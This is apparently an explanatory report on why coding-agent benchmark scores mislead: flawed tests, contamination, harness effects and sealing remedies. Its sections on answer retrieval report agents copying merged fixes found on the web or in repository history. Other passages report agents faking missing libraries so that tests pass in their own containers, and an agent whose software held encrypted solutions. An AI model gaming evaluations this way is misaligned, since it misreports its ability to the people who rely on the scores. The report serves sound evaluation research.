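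Some of those rejections are open to dispute. In django-10973, Django has to hand a database password to another program. The gold patch first converts the password to text, and 25 agent patches that skip this step passed the original test, which tried only a text password. Those patches fail the new test, which uses other kinds of password, such as a whole number. But Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue does not mention such passwords, so the new test arguably demands an unstated detail. Brand and Denain warn that a new test that only the gold patch can pass makes the task harder or impossible. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by having a model find and loosen tests that were tied too closely to the gold patch. Even so, their one in five is best treated as a high estimate, and the 11% from Wang and colleagues, which is based on human judgment but only 77 patches, as a more cautious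 one.

### Auditing SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they raised. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the tasks had material flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks the tests required particular implementation details, as in pylint-4551, and in 18.8% they checked functions the task had not described, as in sympy-18199. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

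This comes to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. The other 418 make up 83.6%, so a model that scores above roughly 84% must have passed some tasks that OpenAI's reviewers thought nearly impossible to pass fairly. Models have since done so, including Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 87.6% according to Centre for Software Excellence. That is about 438 tasks, so it must have passed at least 20 of the flawed ones. The model may have guessed what the developers chose or remembered their solutions from training, or the reviewers may have been too pessimistic about some tasks.

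OpenAI audited tasks that o3 tended to fail, where unfair tests are more common, so the 59.4% does not describe the benchmark as a whole. The 16.4% is a minimum for the whole benchmark, since nobody reviewed the other 362 tasks. The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that accept incorrect code. Because o3 would tend to pass tasks with such tests, most of those tasks never entered the sample.

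Brand and Denain had reached a much lower figure for Epoch AI in June 2025. They took the five best submissions at the time, found 85 tasks that none of them had solved, and checked 40 of these by hand. Fourteen (35%) were invalid. If that rate held for all the unsolved tasks, about 6% of the benchmark would be invalid. If it also held for tasks that only one or two submissions had solved, the share would be about 10%. They estimated a range of 5–10%. Epoch AI still cites that range on its SWE-bench Verified page, although it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

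The number of reviewers probably matters more than the sampling in explaining why OpenAI found a rate of 59.4% and Epoch AI one of 35%. Six engineers reviewing a task separately will notice more than one or two people, and under OpenAI's procedure a single objection was enough to start a second check. Sampling alone does not explain the gap, because both estimates started from tasks that models fail. Brand and Denain even say they judged strictly to get an upper limit.

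Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, avoided the sampling problem by examining all 500 tasks, but they looked only for tests that are too strict. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. A task counted as too strict only if both models said no. On 206 tasks already labeled using human audits and agents' results, this method caught 89% of the overly strict tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the full benchmark.

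The 30 best submissions solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. That gap could mean that hard tasks are more likely to be flagged, so Aggarwal and Hu tested the flags directly. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the overly strict tests and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed them. 61% of these patches now passed, which raised the top submissions' scores by up to 12 points. However, loosening a test also lets wrong code pass. When they forced the model to loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The share of wrongly rejected patches is therefore probably well below 61%, but the difference between the two rates is hard to explain unless many of the flags are right.

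Correcting for false rejections would raise scores by as much as 12 points, and correcting for false acceptances would lower them by 14.6. The two corrections may roughly cancel in an average over many agents, but they need not cancel for each agent, so the average doesn't help a reader tell which of two agents is better.

### Auditing SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended that developers report SWE-Bench Pro results instead. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published the next day, reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done partly with Claude's help. The most common problem was tests that barely checked the required function. One task requires that users be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address.

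OpenAI then audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks and published the results in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on their descriptions, their tests and models' attempts. These tasks went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents with access to the code ran tests and investigated failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, 27.4% of the 731. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed a view before seeing the automated analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarised the results as about 30% broken and retracted its recommendation.

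The engineers and the agents differed most over weak tests, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. As in February, the totals leave out any flaws in the 445 tasks that the first filter let through. OpenAI did not name a replacement. Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

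Datacurve had already audited SWE-Bench Pro in May, when it launched its own benchmark, DeepSWE. It counted wrong verdicts, whereas OpenAI counted broken tasks. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. By this measure, SWE-Bench Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. Datacurve had an interest in this result, and its method counts the judging model's errors as the benchmark's. But it published the tasks and the full records of the runs, and, like OpenAI, it found that overly strict tests were the bigger problem.

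Scale AI, which maintains SWE-Bench Pro, responded in October with a second version, produced with Reflection AI. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, changing or removing 66% of the benchmark. That is more than twice OpenAI's estimate, mainly because it includes other kinds of changes. For 223 of the repaired tasks, the only specific change was to grading files, for example to stop a script from running a whole project's tests when it needed only a few. It is unclear how many of those tasks had ever produced a wrong grade. Unstated requirements, contradictions, weak tests and instructions that gave away the solution account for 212 tasks, or 29% of the benchmark. That is very close to OpenAI's figure, although the two teams may not have picked the same tasks.

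To repair a task, the engineers changed its instructions to state whatever behaviour the hidden tests required. They left the tests themselves alone, with one small exception, and discarded any task whose tests were at fault. For each repaired task, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch wrote a solution from the new instructions, and the repair counted only if that solution passed.

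Scores on the repaired benchmark are far higher. Claude Fable 5.1 solves 99.1% of the 642 remaining tasks, compared with the 81.2% that Anthropic reported on SWE-Bench Pro. Gemini 3.8 Flash solves 94.9%, compared with Google's 61.6%. Dropping bad tasks cannot explain the whole increase. If Google used the 731 public tasks, Gemini passed about 450 of them, and even if all 450 had been kept, they would make up only 70% of the new set. The rest of the increase must come from clearer instructions, repaired graders and different run conditions. Stating a requirement makes a task easier, mostly by removing guesswork. No earlier configuration had passed the Mac scanner task, but all five systems tested on it passed once the instructions included removing ".app".

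The estimates for the two benchmarks differ widely, partly because the auditors examined different tasks and looked for different faults:

| Benchmark | Audit | Tasks examined | Share with flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | Brand and Denain | 40 unsolved tasks, extrapolated | 5–10% |
| Verified | OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 that o3 often failed | at least 16.4% |
| Verified | Aggarwal and Hu | all 500, strict tests only | 23% |
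| Pro | OpenAI, July 2026 | 286 suspicious tasks of 731 | 27.4% (agents), 34.1% (engineers) |
| Pro | Aggarwal and Hu | all 731, strict tests only | 35% |
| Pro | Dan and colleagues | all 731, including grading files | 66% repaired or discarded |

### What grading errors do to a comparison

A short formula links these errors to the published score. Let s be the share of tasks an agent truly solves, a the chance that the grader accepts a wrong solution, and b the chance that it rejects a correct one. The agent passes when it is right and the grader agrees, or when it is wrong and the grader misses the error:

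observed rate = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a = a + s(1 − a − b)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same relationship for language models that act as judges and traces it to work by Rogan and Gladen in 1978. The second form shows that the observed score is a straight line in s. An agent that solves nothing scores a, and an agent that solves everything scores 1 − b. If two agents face the same error rates, a drops out when one score is subtracted from the other:

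observed gap = true gap × (1 − a − b)

Take Datacurve's rates for SWE-Bench Pro, a = 0.085 and b = 0.24, and two agents that truly solve 70% and 60% of the tasks:

first agent: 0.70 × 0.76 + 0.30 × 0.085 = 55.75%

second agent: 0.60 × 0.76 + 0.40 × 0.085 = 49.0%

The true gap of 10 points shrinks to 6.75, because it is multiplied by 1 − 0.085 − 0.24 = 0.675. With Datacurve's rates for DeepSWE, it would be 9.86 points. The loss on SWE-Bench Pro may be even larger. VentureBeat also reports that about a third of all verdicts were wrong. This is about the sum of the two rates, so the rates may be shares of all trials. If so, the chance of rejecting a correct solution is above 24% and the chance of accepting a wrong one is above 8.5%, because each kind of solution made up only part of the trials.

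Datacurve's main selling point for DeepSWE is that models' scores spread over 70 points on it and only 30 on SWE-Bench Pro. Shrinkage could explain part of that difference. Correcting for this by dividing 30 by 0.675 gives a spread of about 44 points, so most of the extra spread would have to come from something else, such as longer and harder tasks.

As long as a and b are the same for every agent and add up to less than 1, grading errors compress a ranking but do not systematically reorder it. Unequal errors can reverse it. Suppose one agent truly solves 70% of the tasks and another 66%, and the grader accepts 5% of wrong solutions from both. The first agent tends to structure its code in its own way, so the tests reject 20% of its correct solutions. The second tends to write what the original developers wrote and loses only 10%:

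first agent: 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 57.5%

second agent: 0.66 × 0.90 + 0.34 × 0.05 = 61.1%

The weaker agent now leads by 3.6 points. Such differences are plausible, because a model that remembers the developers' fix will also know the function name that the tests import. Conversely, Anthropic complained that Fable 5.1 failed on DeepSWE because it did more than the task required. If so, Datacurve's 1.1%, measured months earlier on other models, may be too low for Fable 5.1.

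Stricter grading has changed how agents rank. The agent in first place on SWE-bench Verified when Yu and colleagues did their work fell from 78.8% to 62.2% under the strengthened tests and dropped to fifth. The second-place agent fell only from 77.4% to 65.4% and moved into first. The original tests had apparently accepted more incorrect solutions from the former leader, although the new tests may have rejected some of its correct ones. Chance may also have played a part, since only seven tasks separated the two agents under the original tests.

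If the error rates a and b are known, the true rate is s = (observed rate − a) / (1 − a − b). But a and b can differ between models, so measuring them once and using them for every model can give wrong results. Fiedler (2026) tested this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, using language models to grade two other models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, the factor 1 − a − b differed greatly between the two graded models. With one judge, it was 0.09 for the first and 0.38 for the second. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

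Correcting the scores reliably therefore requires separate error rates for each model, measured by checking a sample of its passes and failures with a more accurate method than the benchmark's own tests. The sample also has to be large. Datacurve reviewed about 90 runs per model on each benchmark. A false-rejection rate of 24% measured on 90 runs has a standard error of 4.5 points, which is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

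## Answers the model has seen or can look up

Even a perfect grader would judge only the finished code, so its score would not show whether the agent worked out the solution or already had it. Benchmarks built from past pull requests are especially prone to this problem because the projects merged the fixes long ago and anyone can read them.

Contamination means that the model's training data included the task or its fix. In answer retrieval, the agent finds the fix during the run, either on the web or in the repository's stored history. Retrieval appears in the record of the agent's actions, and an evaluator can prevent much of it by blocking network access. Blocking access doesn't prevent contamination, which happens before the run starts.

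### What models remember

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, django-14725, the hidden tests require a new parameter called edit_only, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning includes a detail from Django's release notes, that the parameter may have been added around version 4.1. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, so memory can have added at most 6.2 points to the score through them. It may also have raised the score on tasks with fair tests, which this count excludes.

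OpenAI then built an automated probe. For every task in the benchmark, GPT-5 questioned three models: the chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. It had up to 15 turns to draw out details and could change its approach between turns. After each turn, a judge model graded how much new, task-specific information the questioned model had revealed. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not revealed too much.

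Every model tested reproduced some solutions or task text. GPT-5.2 wrote the exact fix for one Django task after seeing a fragment of its description. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function behind a fix in the astronomy library Astropy and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a task's description and patch when given only the task's ID.

A model cannot guess such things from an ID, so the probe establishes that all three had seen some of the material. It does not establish how much higher their scores are as a result. Suppose a model remembers something useful about a share m of the tasks, and its chance of passing those tasks is p₁ with the memory and p₀ without it. Then

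inflation = m × (p₁ − p₀)

If the model remembers 30% of the tasks (m) but would pass 90% of those without recall (p₀), perfect recall adds only 3 points to its score. If it remembers 10% and would otherwise pass 20% of those, recall adds 8 points. Reproducing a patch is evidence only about m, and m is still unknown because OpenAI published examples without a count. The task text that Gemini recited shows how p₀ can be high, because it spells out the corrected pattern that the fix puts into the code, and an agent could take the answer straight from the issue. A model that cannot recite a patch may still remember which file to open, or the function name that a hidden test imports.

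Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure the effect on the score. They first revealed each Verified task to a model piece by piece, without access to the repository, while human experts watched for details not in the prompt. Every model tested showed clear recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled the patch or the tests on more than 18%. They then disguised the repositories by renaming files, functions and classes (Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite), reordering definitions, and rewriting the code near the fix without changing its behaviour. They also reworded the issue, but kept the faults and the tests the same. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

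| Model | Original | Only names changed | Full disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks with the strongest recall) | 56.7 | – | 42.3 |

Scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points, far less than one might expect from the 65% recall rate. Most of the drop came from the new names, and rewording the issue made almost no difference. But LedgerSuite is a worse name than QuerySet for a class that holds database queries, so the new names might slow down even a programmer who had never seen Django.

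To check this, Chen, Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 19 tasks (17.27%) with the disguise and 19 without it. This supports their reading only weakly, because if the disguise had lowered the score by the same proportion as on Verified, the model would have solved just four or five fewer tasks, a difference that chance could hide.

The disguise also removes some legitimate knowledge. Familiarity with Django is useful in real work and differs from remembering a particular fix. On one Django task, the agent submitted the same patch in both repositories but took 217 actions in the disguised one and 37 in the original. The measured drops therefore combine the loss of remembered fixes, the loss of general familiarity, and the difficulty of working with odd names.

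OpenAI's probe found fewer and milder cases of contamination on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. This was one reason OpenAI recommended the benchmark, though it later withdrew the recommendation because of flawed tasks. However, SWE-Bench Pro has turned out to be very vulnerable to models looking up the answers.

### What agents look up

Cursor, the code-editor company, has published the most detailed evidence. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026) describes how Cursor had a model read the records of 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort. The auditing model saw the task and the agent's actions, but not whether the attempt had passed. It found that in 57% of the attempts, the agent had located the merged fix or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost verbatim. In another 9%, the agent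 had found the fix in the repository's history, which extended past the date of the bug. Of the attempts that passed, 63% had retrieved the answer.

Sometimes the environment gave the agent a reason to look for the answer. One task came from the 2019 history of a small command-line program, but the container included a later release of that program. The agent tried to reproduce the bug, failed, and inferred that someone had already fixed it.

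Cursor then repeated the runs with the history removed and the network closed, except for sites that distribute software packages. On SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Cursor also tested the agents on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages:

| Model and effort | Open | Closed | Fall |
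|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

Composer 2.5 scored 0.15 points above GPT-5.4 in the open runs. In the closed runs it scored 3.6 points below, a difference of about 11 tasks, and also fell below Opus 4.6. The gap between Opus versions changed more. Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the open runs and by 6.0 in the closed ones, so about 60% of the apparent gain disappeared. Raising Opus 4.8's reasoning effort from low to maximum also helped less, adding 11.7 points with the web and history available and 7.7 without them.

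Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. It sells a coding agent that competes with those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the article recommends benchmarks built from private code, naming Cursor's CursorBench. But Cursor also reported that its own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro of any model in the study. Jain discloses two features of the setup that affect the size of the drops. Cursor's containers predated a fix by SWE-bench's maintainers that removed later repository history, and agents looked for answers more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

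Some of the fall may come from losing legitimate help, because the closed runs also kept the agent from reading documentation on the web and following links in bug reports, as programmers do. Cursor's data cannot separate this effect from the loss of retrieved answers, but they suggest that most of those answers were unnecessary. If the audited attempts are the ones behind the 87.1% score, passes with a retrieved answer contributed about 55 points of it (63% of 87.1). The score fell by only 14.1 points when Cursor closed the channels, so the agent would have solved roughly three-quarters of those tasks by itself.

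While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues also found that a leading model, which they do not name, copied reference solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved 237 of them again. The other 114 amount to 15.6 percentage points on a 731-task benchmark, although the model would probably have failed some of them on any second attempt. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), which tests agents on the logic of video games, four of five configurations retrieved published source code when they had network access, and all four scored higher than in matching runs without it.

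How much an agent retrieves depends heavily on the model and its instructions. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) removed only the later history from SWE-Bench Pro's containers. Opus 4.6's score fell by 6.87 points and GPT-5.4's by 3.32, while several other models' scores barely changed. Cursor had blocked more ways to find answers, yet found almost no loss for Opus 4.6. Chance may explain part of this difference, since Opus 4.6 had directly opened the change containing the fix in only 4.67% of tasks. When instructed to inspect the history, the small model Qwen3.6 27B scored 17.13 points higher than it did with the history cleaned.

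Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models retrieve answers far more often than older ones, but notes that OpenAI's models do not show this rise. Later data from Dan and colleagues do not fit the trend either. When they left the network open for Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8, it contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. Their repaired tasks state what the tests require, which may give an agent less reason to search.

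### What the remedies cost

Evaluators have five main remedies, and most of them address only one of the two routes.

| Remedy | Answers in the training data | Answers found during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed environment | No protection | Blocks the channels that the evaluator closes |
| Tasks newer than the model | Protects until a later model trains on them | No protection once the fix is public |
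| Tasks from private code | Protects while the code stays private | Protects while the code stays private |
| Memorisation screen | Removes close copies | Can catch close copies, whatever their source |
| Zero for flagged runs | No protection | Removes the cases that reviewers detect |

**Sealed environments.** An evaluator can block known sources of answers or block everything except what the agent needs. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, took the first approach. Its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that agents had found fixes through the repository's history and the network. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub's addresses, but warns that stronger models may find ways around this. Dan and colleagues took the second approach and let the agent connect only to the model.

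The stricter rule removes more legitimate context. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that some issues link to images or other pages that an agent without web access cannot read, but considers this loss smaller than the risk of leaked answers. The rule also prevents the test from measuring how well an agent uses the web, which is part of ordinary programming.

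Blocking network access can create new grading problems. Some agents that could not download a library built a fake version of it outside their patch. The tests passed in the agents' own containers but failed when Dan and colleagues applied the patches in clean ones. An evaluator who graded in the agents' containers would have counted those attempts as passes.

LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems and SWE-rebench collects GitHub issues. Both record each task's date, so an evaluator can select tasks published after a model's release. This guards against memorized answers, but only temporarily, because the next model may train on those tasks. It also doesn't stop an agent with web access from looking up last month's fix as easily as one from 2019.

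Using recent issues doesn't help when the issue itself contains the solution. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 check of one agent's successes on SWE-bench, which found that 32.67% involved a leaked solution. It explains that an issue may include the intended algorithm or a link to the merged fix, which the agent is allowed to read.

Fresh sets are also hard to compare with older ones. GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of Verified and 17.27% of the 110 recent SWE-rebench tasks. Contamination may not explain the whole 29.5-point gap, because the two sets may also differ in difficulty and test quality. Benchmarks built from contest problems have similar weaknesses. *Every benchmark is broken* quotes the rival LiveCodeBench Pro team, who criticise the original LiveCodeBench for weak tests, uneven difficulty, and being unable to isolate the effect of answers found by searching.

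Any change to a benchmark's tasks also requires evaluators to run the agents again. A benchmark that changes monthly therefore needs a monthly budget for new runs, or its leaderboard will mix scores from different tests. Terminal-Bench now numbers its releases so users can tell when old results are no longer comparable.

Using tasks from code that has never been public can keep a model from seeing the answers beforehand or looking them up. Keeping only the task list private is not enough. FrontierCode's current tasks are unreleased, but they require changes to real open-source projects, so an agent with web access may still find the original pull request.

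New private tasks take a lot of work to create. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* puts the effort at 40 hours per task, which comes to 6,000 hours for the original 150 tasks, or about three years of full-time work for one person. It also matters who holds the tasks, because Cognition and Cursor both sell coding agents, and outsiders cannot inspect either company's private tasks for the kinds of flaws that auditors found in SWE-bench.

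**Memorisation screens.** A developer can also keep a public benchmark and remove the tasks on which a model's answer looks remembered. *E2E-SWE* (2026), in which agents build whole programs from a specification, measures the overlap between generated and reference code. It takes every run of 12 consecutive tokens in the generated code and calculates the share that also occurs in the reference:

containment = |G₁₂ ∩ R₁₂| / |G₁₂|

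Here G₁₂ and R₁₂ are the collections of 12-token runs in the generated code and the reference code. The highest containment was 98.38% for Claude Fable 5 and 14.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With differences this large, contamination may not cancel out when a reader compares two models.

The measure misses lightly edited copies. Changing one token breaks as many as 12 runs, so changing every twelfth token reduces containment to zero. *PatchBench* (2026) reports a case in which an agent reproduced a developer's safety check at the same place in the code, but with a new comment and different error messages. A patch can also resemble the original fix without memorisation, because a small fault may have only one natural fix. *DDBench* (2026) compared 204 passing patches with the original fixes, examined the 53 closest by hand, and found no strong evidence of memorisation, but could not rule it out.

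Anthropic used a broader screen in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A Claude model estimated the probability that each patch came from memory, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce, and a second check looked for copied comments. If any model's attempt at a task exceeded the threshold, Anthropic removed that task for all models. At the reference setting, this removed 8–15% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro. Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 narrowed by at most 3.5 points. Its smallest original lead was 9.5 points, on Multilingual, so it kept a clear lead on all three.

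This is good evidence that copied patches do not explain the improvement from one Claude model to the next. It does not show how much either model's score is inflated, and the screen would miss a remembered function name in otherwise original code.

**Zero for flagged runs.** The last remedy leaves the web open and penalises agents that use it to find the answer. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* requires a full record of every passing attempt, which a judge model reads. Attempts that used a retrieved solution score zero, though submitters can challenge the decision. Terminal-Bench treats tampering by submitters as a separate offence and removes the whole submission. It had found one agent whose software contained encrypted solutions.

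The judge has to distinguish research from copying. In its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, Artificial Analysis tells its Terminal-Bench judge to consider what the agent obtained, not where it connected. The agent is allowed to read a library's documentation, and a search for the solution that finds nothing is also allowed. Obtaining the reference solution is not, even if the agent rewrites it in its own words. For FrontierCode, a program first scans each record for known warning signs and sends the less certain cases to a judge model. Because the checks differ, Artificial Analysis warns against comparing rates of flagged attempts across benchmarks.

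Judges miss some cheating and flag some legitimate work. NIST, the US standards institute, found it useful to start with "overzealous" model reviewers that flag too much, then have people check the flagged cases and refine the criteria. This reduces the risk of missing a whole type of cheating but requires more human work.

Scoring retrieved answers as zero can also understate an agent's coding ability. If Cursor had done this, Opus 4.8's score would have fallen from 87.1% to about 32%, compared with 73.0% in the sealed environment. The lower score counts many tasks the agent could solve without help as failures, so it reflects the agent's tendency to look up answers as well as its coding ability. An explicit instruction not to search for the fix might narrow the gap, if the agent followed it.

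## The harness and the effort setting

Blocking the web limits what an agent can access, but the model's behavior within those limits still depends on its harness. An evaluator can change the harness or raise the reasoning effort and still report the results under the same model name.

### What the harness decides

At the start of each turn, the harness assembles the text the model will read: instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the task and the history so far. It also controls how much old output stays in that history and when the run ends. Changing any of these choices can turn a failure into a pass.

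A harness can instruct the model to write a plan before it acts, then show it the current version at every turn. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four open models on SWE-bench Verified in a harness whose parts could be switched on and off separately. Planning raised the score of Nemotron-3 30B, the smallest model, from 13.6% to 25.2%, and reduced the share of its runs that ended before it had edited any file from 69% to 28%. The much larger Nemotron-3 550B scored slightly lower with planning (65.8% against 67.8%), but its cost per task fell by 30%, largely because it used fewer turns to recheck finished work.

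Tools matter in a similar way. The full tool set in this harness has separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, while the reduced set leaves little besides the command line. With the reduced set, Nemotron-3 30B fell from 25.2% to 10.2%, whereas Nemotron-3 550B improved from 65.8% to 69.4% and cost less than half as much. The 30B model kept calling tools that had been removed, and on Terminal-Bench 66% of its runs ended after such a call. The 550B model apparently did better and cost less because it packed several operations into one command.

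The harness also has to manage the history, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Every file and test log the agent opens takes up some of that space, and a harness that never trims the history has to end the run when the window is full, even if the task is unfinished. With a window of 32,000 tokens, Nemotron-3 550B solved 6.4% of the tasks without trimming. It solved between 51% and 58% when the harness cut old outputs down to short stubs, had the model summarise them, or did both.

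A harness may also help a model recover when a step goes wrong. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran the model Qwen3.8-27B in two widely used harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode. Both limit the length of a single reply. Claude Code cut replies off in 52 attempts, but it then prompted the model to continue, and only one attempt ended there. OpenCode does not do this, and 34 of its attempts ended with the cut-off reply. Of those, 33 failed.

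Finally, scores depend on when a run is stopped and how timed-out runs are graded. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) cancelled any run still going after 20 minutes and graded whatever code existed by then. Of the 81 graded runs that hit the limit, 22 passed. With Claude Opus 4.8, a vendor-neutral harness called deepagents ran out of time in 32 of 160 attempts, 11 of which passed, while Anthropic's own harness ran out of time once. A design document written before the study called for counting every timeout as a failure. Under that rule, deepagents' pass rate would have dropped from 50% to about 43%, putting it nearly six points behind Anthropic's harness instead of one point ahead.

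### How far the harness can move a score

The widest gaps appear on public leaderboards. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) lists nine Terminal-Bench entries that all use Claude Opus 4.6. The model scored 58.0% in Claude Code, 62.9% in Terminal-Bench's own harness, Terminus 2, and 79.8% in ForgeCode, a harness from a company of the same name.

The model is the same in all nine entries, so something else produced the 21.8-point spread, though not necessarily the harness alone. Different teams submitted the entries, and each could choose its own settings and adjust its harness while watching its score on the same public tasks. Some of ForgeCode's lead may come from fitting those tasks, in which case it would shrink on others. Teams whose harnesses did badly also had no reason to submit. The adapter that connects a harness to the benchmark can distort the score too. Liu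 and Han cite a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one.

In a controlled comparison, one evaluator runs the same model on the same tasks and changes only the harness. CAIS came close to this on SWE-Bench Pro, where it ran OpenAI's models in both Codex and Terminus-2, which offers only a command line. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with every run at the "xhigh" effort setting.

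| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | OpenAI's own figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | 52.4 |

Codex outperformed Terminus-2 in every comparison, by margins that CAIS puts at 4% for GPT-5.4 and up to 25% for the older GPT-5. Small models gained the most from Codex. GPT-5.4 leads GPT-5.4-nano by 13.1 points in Terminus-2 but by only 2.6 in Codex, so a buyer deciding whether the bigger model is worth its price could reach very different conclusions depending on the harness. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching harnesses changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking, more than any other choice in setting up the benchmark.

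Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, kept even the harness the same and changed only its configuration. In the plain version, the model received the whole conversation at each turn, and the run stopped when the conversation no longer fitted in the context window. The other version began shortening old tool outputs once the text filled half the window. It left the newest four outputs whole and kept only the beginning and end of each older one, with a length limit that halved each time the output's age doubled. In one Django task, an early output shrank from 26,684 characters to 512. If the model kept repeating a failing command, or kept rereading files without editing any, this version prompted it to change its approach. It also had a few rules that corrected predictable mistakes in commands.

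Lewis ran the open model Qwen3.6-35B once per task in each version, on 169 Verified tasks with a context window of 20,480 tokens. Complete solutions rose from 43 with the plain version to 72 with the new one. The model solved 34 tasks only with the new version and 5 only with the plain one. Three other models also improved under the same rules. Devstral improved the most, from 22 solutions to 53.

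Most of this comes from the size of the context window. With 43,008 tokens the new version led by 87 solutions to 76, and with 262,144 tokens the two were nearly level, at 101 and 102. The plain version had been losing runs because it cut them short. At the smallest window, the new version let the model take twice as many turns in total. Fan and colleagues saw the same decline on Verified, where the average benefit of trimming fell from 35.7 points with a 32,000-token window to 2.7 points with 128,000. A model with a large window therefore gains little from trimming on bugs the size of SWE-bench's. Longer tasks could still fill a large window. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* entry, a single task can run for 20 hours.

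Liu and Han provide the main evidence against large harness effects. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent without internet access. They also repeated runs with nothing changed to see how much of each difference was due to chance. On the 45 hardest Verified tasks, changing the harness typically changed the result on 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same agent. Changing the model changed the result on 26%. On the easier tasks, which four of the models also attempted, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.1% in Claude Code, 93.4% in OpenCode and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent.

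Other controlled studies also found modest differences. Arjmandi compared each developer's harness with deepagents on 80 private tasks. Anthropic's harness scored 1.25 points lower than deepagents with Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's scored 1.25 points higher with GPT-5.5, but the margins of error allow for gaps of several points either way. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 terminal tasks and found gaps of 0 to 8 points, most of which could be due to chance.

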